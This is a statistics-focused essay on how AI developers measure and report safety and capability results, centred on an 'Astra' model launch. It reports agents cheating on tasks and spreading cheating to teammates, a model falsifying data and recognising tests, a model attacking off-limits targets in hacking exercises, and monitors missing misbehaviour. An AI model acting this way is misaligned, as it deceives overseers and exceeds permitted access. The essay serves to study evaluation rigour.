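The rule of three assumes independent trials, and safety tests often have far fewer of them than the reported total. In another test of dots, OpenAI ran the agent 100 times and sent it 166 malicious emails in each run. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the emails were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.018% per email.

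An agent that follows instructions in one malicious email may follow those in the rest. If every attack in a run succeeds or fails together, there are 100 independent trials and the bound is 3% per email, 166 times the bound that treats each email as independent. The right bound is probably between the two. Neither covers attackers who use different methods, because an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-Red wrote all the emails.

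Repeating a few scenarios causes the same problem. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both 4.1%, and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%. The confidence interval for Opus was 1.2% to 7.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios belong to 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

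A score of about 4% can mean that a model cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario, or that it always cheats in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, the tester has seen one bad scenario out of 25, and the Wilson interval for the share of bad scenarios is 0.7% to 19.5%. A clustered standard error (see "Calculating the uncertainty of a single score") would account, at least roughly, for cheating being concentrated in particular scenarios.

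By the exact version of the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in any run could cheat in up to 11% of similar scenarios. If a model that cheats in one scenario also cheats in every other scenario in the same environment, it could cheat in up to 24% of environments. Repeating the same 25 scenarios more times would not lower either figure.

The tracker can still distinguish models whose cheating rates are far apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, 62 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra. Even if each model cheated in either all or none of its runs of a given scenario, the standard error of that gap would be about 10 points. The 3.3-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is much less certain. If Fable's interval is as wide as Opus's, that gap is at most about two standard errors, unless a paired comparison on the 25 scenarios makes the estimate more precise.

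Failures can also stop being independent after release, when agents work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing agents one at a time can therefore seriously underestimate how often they would cheat in a team, where failures would come in batches.

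### Failures that the tester misses

Two audits of cheating on cybersecurity tests reported very different rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at 23 tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of passes involved cheating. An earlier NIST audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges.

The two percentages have different denominators, because one is a share of passes and the other is a share of logs. Kouremetis also reports that models passed 41.5% of all attempts, and passed 26.1% without cheating. Cheated passes were therefore 15.4% of all attempts, still about 50 times the NIST rate. Different models and tools may explain part of the gap, and a more thorough search for cheating may explain the rest.

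Large tests usually rely on an automated monitor to find failures. The UK's AI Security Institute checked its monitor against known examples of cheating but warns that the monitor may still miss some cases, so it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches a share s of failures, the true rate is roughly the observed rate divided by s, ignoring false alarms. When the monitor finds no failures in n trials, the rule of three's upper bound rises from 3/n to 3/(n × s), so a monitor that catches half of all failures doubles the bound.

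In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol received 73, a ratio of 0.47 with a 95% interval of 0.31 to 0.70. If the monitor caught Astra's misbehaviour only 70% as often as Sol's, the improvement would no longer be statistically significant, and at 47% it would disappear. OpenAI could test for such a blind spot by planting known misbehaviour in transcripts from both models and publishing how much of it the monitor catches.

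### Showing that a model is no worse

To claim that a model is no worse than its predecessor, a developer needs a noninferiority test. Before seeing the results, the developer sets a noninferiority margin, the largest worsening that would still count as "no worse". The developer then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in the failure rate. The claim holds if the worst end of the interval is within the margin.

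In this invented example, the margin is 2 percentage points and lower rates are better:

| Trials per model | Old model | New model | 95% interval for the change | Significantly worse? | No worse, by this margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.0% | 5.0% | −1.6 to +3.6 | No | Not shown |
| 500 | 4.0% | 4.0% | −2.4 to +2.4 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 5.0% | +0.2 to +1.8 | Yes | Yes |
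| 5,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% | −0.8 to +0.8 | No | Yes |

A developer might call the result in the first row "not statistically significant", but the failure rate could still have nearly doubled. In the third row, the new model is significantly worse but still passes the noninferiority test, because the worsening is smaller than the maximum the developer had decided to tolerate.

An equivalence test, which supports a claim of parity, requires both ends of the interval to lie within the margin. The last two rows pass this test too. (Equivalence tests often use a 90% interval, which corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.)

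If both models truly fail 4% of the time, the developer needs about 1,500 trials per model for an 80% chance of passing the noninferiority test with a margin of 2 percentage points. Halving the margin to 1 point raises this to about 6,000. A developer with a small test therefore has a reason to choose a wide margin, so it should justify the margin by the harm the extra failures would do.

A margin in percentage points can also be too loose for rare failures. A 2-point margin would let Sol's circumvention rate rise from 0.29% to 2.29%, almost eight times as high. A limit on the ratio of the new rate to the old one works better for such failures. If each of five successive models may be 2 points worse than the last, the failure rate can climb from 4% to 14% without any release failing its test. Comparing every new model with the same fixed reference model prevents this drift.

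Poor measurement also makes a noninferiority claim easier to support. If the grader misses half of all failures in both models, a true worsening of 3 points looks like 1.5 and falls within the 2-point margin. A tester can guard against this by including a model that is known to be worse. If the test cannot detect that model's extra failures, it is not sensitive enough to support a noninferiority claim about the new model.

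One result in the Astra card shows what is missing. In its section on challenging prompts, OpenAI writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all safety evaluations. The sentence may refer only to that section, because a later table gives Astra an average cybersecurity safety score of 0.970 on real chats, down from 0.983 for Sol. (On the most realistic agent tests, the score rose from 0.985 to 0.997.)

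Whether 0.970 is "on par" with 0.983 depends on the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the observed drop of 1.3 points is too large. With a margin of 2 points, OpenAI would need a standard error below 0.36 points, which would require about 3,600 chats per model if each chat is scored as either safe or unsafe.

### Showing that a model is below a threshold

A claim that a model stays below a danger threshold works like a noninferiority claim, with the threshold in place of the old model's rate plus the margin. Three tests in the system card come out differently:

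| Test | Astra's score | 95% interval | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 45.4%, counting refusals as successes | 36% to 55% | 54% |
| Debugging OpenAI's research, 41 bugs | 78.0% | 63% to 88% | Not stated in the text |
| Predicting how well virus shells package DNA, 1,100 variants | Correlation of 0.528 | 0.48 to 0.57 | 0.600 |

The intervals are estimates that assume the items are independent, with one attempt at each. On the protocol test, the threshold lies just inside the interval, so the result does not quite show that Astra is below it. This made no practical difference, because OpenAI treated Astra as highly capable in biology based on other tests. On the debugging test, the score supports OpenAI's statement that Astra is below the threshold only if the threshold is above 88%.

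The third test has enough items to support the claim statistically, but its threshold is a weaker point. OpenAI chose the threshold with expert advice and calls it preliminary.

A threshold can also have sampling error. The 54% threshold on the protocol test is the 80th percentile of 19 scientists' scores. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the true 80th percentile runs from the 12th-lowest score to the highest.

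An interval also doesn't cover what the model could have done with better tools or prompts. This is why OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound on the model's potential capabilities. The upper end of an interval bounds only the average score under the tested conditions, and a determined attacker might do better.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The main concern is whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous biology, and question sets about laboratory work measure this only indirectly. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested it more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet, on tasks that together represented the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The team preregistered the trial and did not tell the investigators who was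 in which group.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core set of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | p = 0.76 |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | p = 0.059 |
| Success on a typical task, all data combined | 1.4 times as high | – | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The main outcome was completion of the core tasks, which 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it managed. The difference was not significant, and a 95% interval for it runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points.

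At that confidence level, the trial therefore rules out that mid-2025 models let a large share of novices complete the work, but it does not rule out a gain of 7 points, which would double the completion rate. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a benefit on this outcome only if the true completion rate with AI were about 20%, three times the rate without it.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and the combined estimate is a 40% higher success rate, but its interval also includes a moderate reduction. If a success could lead to a catastrophe, a doubling from a low base may matter more than the lack of a significant result.

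The trial also tested models more than a year older than Astra. OpenAI writes that further laboratory studies may change its decision to treat Astra as highly capable in biology. A null result from another trial of this size would be weak grounds for relaxing that decision. To justify relaxing it, a developer would need to run a larger trial and decide beforehand the largest increase in the completion rate from AI assistance that it would accept.

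### Models that recognise tests

All these methods rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. OpenAI's card includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and put Astra and Sol in a simulated research task. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and Sol did so in 36 of 100. Chance could not plausibly explain that gap.

Apollo nevertheless considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, because its testing time was short and Astra's written reasoning often mentioned being tested (in 41.1% of samples at the xhigh effort setting and 50.6% at max).

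If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, its misbehaviour rate in the other runs is the observed rate divided by the share of runs in which it did not recognise the test. If Astra recognised the test in half of the runs, its 0.17% becomes 0.34%, which is still low. If it did so in 95% of them, mostly without mentioning it in its reasoning, the figure is 3.4%. Nobody can tell from the reasoning alone how often Astra recognised a test without mentioning it, so the data don't show which correction is right. More runs would measure the 0.17% more precisely but would not settle this.

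OpenAI partly checked whether test awareness explained the improvement in its simulation of internal coding work. After it removed every task in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. This makes that explanation less likely, but the check covers only awareness that the models wrote down.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. According to the card, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and AISI does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. The attack rate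 was also about thirty times higher under the first set of instructions than under the second, so a failure rate measured under one set of conditions may not apply under another.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR considered a broader safety claim in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

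METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An underpowered test has the same weakness, since a reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. An argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited also has to be made again for each stronger model.

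Anthropic withheld some examples from the published version of the report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside readers therefore had reason to be more confident than METR was.

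## Applying reporting rules from medicine and economics

METR could see evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public, but most readers of a release see only what the developer chose to publish. Readers of drug trials used to have the same problem, because a company could measure a dozen outcomes and publish only the one that had improved. Medicine and economics have since adopted rules that make this harder, and the main rules have equivalents for model releases.

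### Five rules

| Rule | What researchers do | Equivalent for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | Enter the trial in a public registry before it starts | List the benchmarks and rival models before testing |
| Named primary outcome | Choose the result that will decide whether the treatment worked | Name the benchmark that will decide "best at coding" |
| Account of every participant | Report how many people joined, left and were analysed | Report how many runs started, crashed, hit a limit and were scored |
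| Pre-analysis plan | Write down the exclusions and calculations in advance | Fix the harness, effort setting, number of runs and treatment of refusals |
| Replication package | Publish the data and code | Publish the result of every item and the scoring code |

CONSORT 2025, the checklist for randomised trials, has 30 items. These include a flow diagram showing what happened to the participants, and the size of each main effect with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval. Researchers may add unplanned outcomes but have to say so.

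A flow diagram for a benchmark would start with the number of attempts (items multiplied by runs), then show how many ended in crashes, timeouts or refusals, and end with the number scored. Anthropic's Terminal-Bench figures for Fable 5 come close to this because they include how often another model took over.

Pre-analysis plans and replication packages are more typical of economics. A plan has to be specific enough that two people given the same data would do the same analysis. OpenAI's rule for the Astra table, "the maximum at any effort", could appear in such a plan, but only if the plan also stated the number of settings and runs, since these determine how much chance inflates the maximum.

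### Whether the rules worked

The best-known evidence for registration comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, after the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov launched.

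Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. Had the researchers not named a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented those results as the main finding. A model developer could do the same with a launch table of 40 rows.

Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, so they could not isolate the effect of registration. Standard heart treatment also improved over those decades, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. But the share of trials with placebo controls hardly changed, and industry sponsorship did not affect the chance of a positive result, so neither explains the drop.

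The evidence from economics is less encouraging about registration alone. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the p-value drops below 0.05, which produces an excess of results just below that threshold. Preregistered studies showed about as much of this excess as other studies, but studies with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less. More careful researchers may be more likely to write a plan, which could explain part of the difference.

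If OpenAI had registered only that it would report ARC-AGI-3 for the Astra launch, it could have published either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. A plan that also specified the harness would have determined which score to report.

Reporting checklists seem to help modestly. In *Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials (CONSORT) and the Completeness of Reporting*, Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) reviewed studies of earlier versions of the CONSORT checklist. Trials in journals that endorsed it had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of these differences were statistically significant.

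Someone also has to check that researchers follow the rules. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) compared the outcomes reported in 67 trials with those planned beforehand. The trials appeared in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed the CONSORT reporting guidelines. In 58 of the trials, the discrepancies warranted a correction letter, and the journals published only 23 of the letters.

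Replication packages make this kind of checking much easier. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues reran 110 papers from economics and political science journals that require authors to share data and code. They reproduced more than 85% of the results and found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Readers could not have found most of those errors from the published tables.

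Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients, so a company cannot easily run it in secret and register it afterwards. A developer can run a small benchmark in a day on a model that nobody else can access, look at the score, and then register the test as if it had not yet been run. Registration would be convincing only if the developer registered before training ended, or if an outside organisation held the questions until the plan was public.

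### What the AI standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) presents STREAM, the most detailed standard for reporting dangerous-capability tests. Its authors developed the standard with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 covers chemical and biological benchmarks, and graders can use it to score a system card criterion by criterion.

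STREAM's minimum for reporting uncertainty is a confidence interval with its level, a standard error or another suitable measure. For full credit, the developer must also give the number of runs and put the uncertainty in text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. Other criteria cover the number of items, the results that would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether the developer had preregistered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong. STREAM also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release, which no CONSORT item does.

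STREAM lets evaluators choose their uncertainty measure, so a developer could get full credit with an interval that is too narrow for the claim it supports. In STREAM's own example answer, an invented model scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. That interval matches two standard errors on each side if variation between runs is the only source of error. The other numbers in the example suggest a test of about 32 questions. For a claim about similar questions in general, the interval would be closer to 39% to 55%.

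NIST AI 800-2, NIST's voluntary guidance on benchmark tests, is still a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced it on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and suitably qualified claims. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, a Princeton team asked NIST to make reliability a goal of testing alongside accuracy, which would make variation between runs a separate result.

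No final version appears on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the website of the renamed office that wrote the draft. In November the office released a draft on another kind of test, uplift studies, which measure how much AI helps people do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on that draft until 22 February 2027.

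The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, has already finished its own guidance, which builds on the NIST draft. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to report uncertainty, run several trials per item and, where possible, use a power analysis to choose the number of items. It calls preregistration best practice and describes a strict form in which the evaluator drafts and approves the report of the results before getting access to the model. An evaluator who has already written "A leads B by __ points on __" has little room to change the question later.

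As a rule of thumb, the network suggests tuning prompts on 70–80% of a benchmark's items and using the other 20–30% for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune on the items they report. This is hard to follow on small benchmarks. On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, it would leave 23 to 34 tasks for the final score and raise the standard error of a 74% score from 4.1 points to between 7.5 and 9.1. For a benchmark this small, it would be better to tune on a different set of tasks.

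The guidance is for outside evaluators using automated tests, so it doesn't directly cover OpenAI's launch table. It also excludes the interpretation of results, such as the claim that a model is "the world's most intelligent model."

The Evaluation Cards system, whose audit is described in the second section, is more permissive and has no grades or pass mark. Reuel and colleagues included a field for a preregistration link, but it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This may be partly because the databases they used mainly record scores and settings.

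The system also flags results from different sources that differ by more than 5%, regardless of the size of the test. On a 41-problem test, a difference of three answers would trigger the flag even though it could easily be chance. On a 10,000-item test, a 4-point gap would not trigger it, although the gap would be about seven standard errors if the two results were independent. If each record included the number of items and runs, the software could replace the fixed limit with one based on the standard error.

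### What the law requires

California's SB 53 applies to companies whether or not they have signed up to a standard. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), large frontier developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model. The law doesn't mention sample sizes or confidence intervals. It encourages, but does not require, developers to match industry best practice in these disclosures.

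SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban could apply to a claim that a model is below a danger threshold, but it would not apply to a claim that a model is "the best model for software engineering".

Statistical standards could enter the law indirectly. Each large developer has to publish a framework describing how it approaches using national and international standards. If NIST finished AI 800-2, developers might have to explain what they do with it, though they could still decline to follow it.

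New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) lists the act's main duties as publishing a safety framework and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty involves statistics. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them, but later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

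The European Union comes closest to asking for statistics. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), evaluations of models with systemic risk should have "internal validity". A company can show this with, for example, large enough samples and "measuring statistical significance and statistical power", but it could choose other evidence. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also ignore the code and show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

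The public would see little of this evidence anyway. Companies that sign the code must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations on request. They only have to publish a summary with "high-level descriptions" of the results, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026, a month before the Astra launch, so European officials may be able to get figures that aren't available to readers of the announcement.

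Even the US government's framework for testing frontier models is hard to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it.

None of the three sets of rules requires a developer to publish a confidence interval, so the claims in a launch announcement depend mostly on what the company is willing to say.

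### The Astra launch, claim by claim

The next table applies the rules to claims by OpenAI. All come from the announcement except the one about safety evaluations, which is from the system card. The last column gives the strongest wording that the published evidence supports. Most of the calculations behind it are in earlier sections.

| OpenAI's words | Rule | Missing information | Wording the evidence would allow |
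|---|---|---|---|
| "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" | Named primary outcome | What decides "most intelligent"; rivals' scores on five of six alignment tests | Astra has the top score on 21 of 27 tests with a rival's score, but is fourth of six on the Intelligence Index |
| "the best model for software engineering to date" | Named primary outcome, with an interval | The deciding benchmark; item-level results | Astra is one of several leading models for software engineering |
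| "The world's best computer use model" | Complete comparison | Scores for Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra scores highest of the models listed on three tests, which do not include Fable 5.1 |
| "sets new records across a suite of math and science evaluations" | All planned outcomes | Any mention in the text of Humanity's Last Exam | Astra has the top score on three of four academic tests and trails three Claude models on the other |
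| "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" | Same conditions for each model | Astra's score in the standard harness | Astra scores 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features and 62.7% in the standard harness |
| "a perfect score of 100%" (ExploitBench) | Number analysed | Number of tasks | Astra solved every ExploitBench task, and succeeded 39.0% of the time on 20 newer vulnerabilities |
| "1.9x faster task completion" | One change at a time | Number of tasks; an interval; Sol's speed in the updated Codex | With Astra and an updated Codex, tasks take just over half as long as with Sol in the current version |
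| "three times less likely" than Sol to misstate its abilities | Effect with its precision | Number of questions; an interval | Astra misstated its abilities in 4.2% of cases and Sol in 12.2% |
| "fewer misaligned outcomes than any other frontier models tested" | Rules for choosing items | Number of tasks; how OpenAI chose them | On one internal test, Astra's rate was 2.4%, compared with 9.5% to 22.0% for four other models |
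| "on par with or better than" Sol across safety evaluations | Noninferiority margin | The margin; number of chats | Astra's cybersecurity safety score fell from 0.983 to 0.970 on real chats and rose from 0.985 to 0.997 on realistic agent tests |
| "did this in 0% of cases" (attacking an off-limits target) | Account of every run | Exact number of runs | Astra did this in none of at least 400 runs, so its true rate on this test is probably below 1%, compared with about half for Sol |
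| "A step change in professional work" | Named primary outcome | Number of workflows | Astra completes more than twice as many AutomationBench workflows as Sol |
| "solved 88.0% of tasks in a single attempt" (SRE-Bench) | Number analysed | Number of tasks (the scores fit 131) | As written, adding that the 32-point lead over Sol is too large for chance |
| "infinitely many pairs occur within this smaller distance" (prime numbers) | Replication package | Number of failed attempts | As written |

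The last four claims hold up or become stronger. An upper limit on the misbehaviour rate is more informative for a customer than "0% of cases". The AutomationBench result is easy to check and more impressive than "a step change in professional work", which is too vague to check. A gain of 23.3 points would be significant with as few as 30 independent workflows.

The prime-number claim needs no statistics. Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, improving on a recent bound of 240. OpenAI published the proof, so mathematicians can check it. The number of failed attempts would matter for a claim about how often Astra makes discoveries, but it doesn't affect whether this proof is correct.

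The claim about misstated abilities probably gets the direction of the difference right, but its estimate of the size is imprecise. If the test had 500 independent questions for each model, the 95% interval for the "three times" ratio would run from about 1.8 to 4.7. With 100 questions for each model, the difference would narrowly miss statistical significance, though a paired test might reach it.

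Task selection is a bigger worry for the claim about misaligned outcomes. With 125 independent tasks, Astra's 2.4% and Fable 5.1's 9.5% would be about three and twelve failures, a significant difference. But OpenAI describes its computer-use test as a set of tasks "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior". If OpenAI chose tasks on which Sol had misbehaved, Sol's 22.0% would overstate how often it misbehaves in general, and the comparison would favour Astra. If it chose them with an early version of Astra, the comparison would be biased against Astra. Drug trials have to report who was eligible and how the researchers recruited them, and a sentence on how OpenAI chose the tasks would give readers the equivalent information.

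The speed claim has a different flaw. OpenAI changed the model and the Codex harness at the same time, so Sol might also be faster in the new harness. Customers who switch get both changes and can rely on the 1.9 figure, but it doesn't measure the speed of Astra alone.

### Objections from developers

Developers can object that repeated runs are expensive. At the June price for Fable 5 at maximum effort, one pass through DeepSWE cost about $2,400, so four more passes would add almost $10,000 for one model on one benchmark. At that rate, the extra passes would cost about $2.3 million for 40 rows and six models, a serious sum even for a large company. The international network accepts that budgets limit what evaluators can do and does not settle which practices they should prioritize.

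Developers can report the number of runs without extra computation, and a single run is enough to calculate a confidence interval if the test has a reasonable number of items. They can save repeated runs for the few benchmarks their main claims depend on.

A more serious objection is that requiring a detailed plan for every launch could delay products or become a formality that nobody reads. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies test models under intense time pressure from commercial schedules, and a model may still be changing in the week before release.

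A developer could avoid most of the delay by publishing one plan for all its releases and listing any departures from it at each launch. The plan would specify the benchmarks, harnesses, effort settings and handling of refusals, and would apply to whichever version of the model the company ships. Staff would also have fewer decisions to make in the final week, when mistakes are most likely. OpenAI's repeated changes to Astra's published hallucination rate suggest that haste already causes errors.

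Some test items have to stay secret, for safety or to prevent contamination. STREAM proposes giving the sensitive details to an independent organisation, such as a government institute, and printing that organisation's statement in the system card. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows. Neither safety nor contamination is a reason to withhold an item count or an interval, because these do not reveal the content of any question.

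The last objection, that an announcement is not a scientific paper, is a fair argument against putting every number in the headline. Readers want to know what the product does, and a page full of confidence intervals would put most of them off. But medical abstracts are often only about 300 words long, and the CONSORT guideline for abstracts still includes the main effect and its precision. OpenAI's announcement also has room for detail. None of its 17 footnotes gives a confidence interval, though one quotes a long message that Astra received on a coding test.

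Developers also have a commercial reason to resist such rules. If one company writes "among the best" while its competitors keep writing "the best", it may lose customers. Medical journals solved a similar problem in 2005 by refusing to publish trials that had not been registered. AI companies publish on their own websites, so no editor can turn them down. Benchmark and leaderboard maintainers are the nearest equivalent to editors, and they could refuse to list a developer's own score unless it comes with the results for each item.

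### A minimum report

A developer that rejects everything else could still publish four things for each row of its table:

1. **Item count:** how many items the benchmark has and how many each model attempted.
2. **Run count:** how many times each model attempted each item, and whether the score is an average or a maximum.
3. **Interval:** a 95% confidence interval for each score and for the gap to the main rival, with a note on whether it covers only these items or similar ones too.
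4. **Paired item-level results:** a file with each model's result on every item, under the same item labels for all models.

The first three fit in a footnote. For Astra on DeepSWE, it might read:

Astra averaged 74.1% on 113 tasks, each run four times (95% interval 66.8 to 81.4). It led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.3 points (interval −6.1 to +6.7). The intervals include the uncertainty in generalizing from these tasks to similar ones.

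The intervals in this example depend on the assumptions that a quarter of the variance comes from differences between runs and that the two models' single-run results have a correlation of 0.5. OpenAI has the data for its own model, so it would not need to make assumptions about it.

The file of item-level results is also small. Six models with four runs on 113 tasks produce 2,712 results, which take up less than three kilobytes if stored as ones and zeros. For a secret benchmark, developers could identify items by anonymous numbers, as long as every company uses the same ones. A developer that copies a rival's score from elsewhere may not have the rival's item-level results, but it can still publish its own. Once the rival does the same, anyone can combine the two files.

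The file is the most valuable of the four because it lets outsiders correct the other three. A reader could use it to run a paired test, recalculate an interval that didn't account for groups of related items, or drop tasks that later turn out to be broken.

A minimum report would not reveal benchmarks that the developer ran and left out. To address this, the developer would have to name the deciding benchmark for each major claim before testing the model, which takes one sentence per claim. For one claim, the developer could have written simply, "We will call this model our best for software engineering if it beats Sol on DeepSWE by a statistically significant margin." Astra would not have met that criterion on the published scores.
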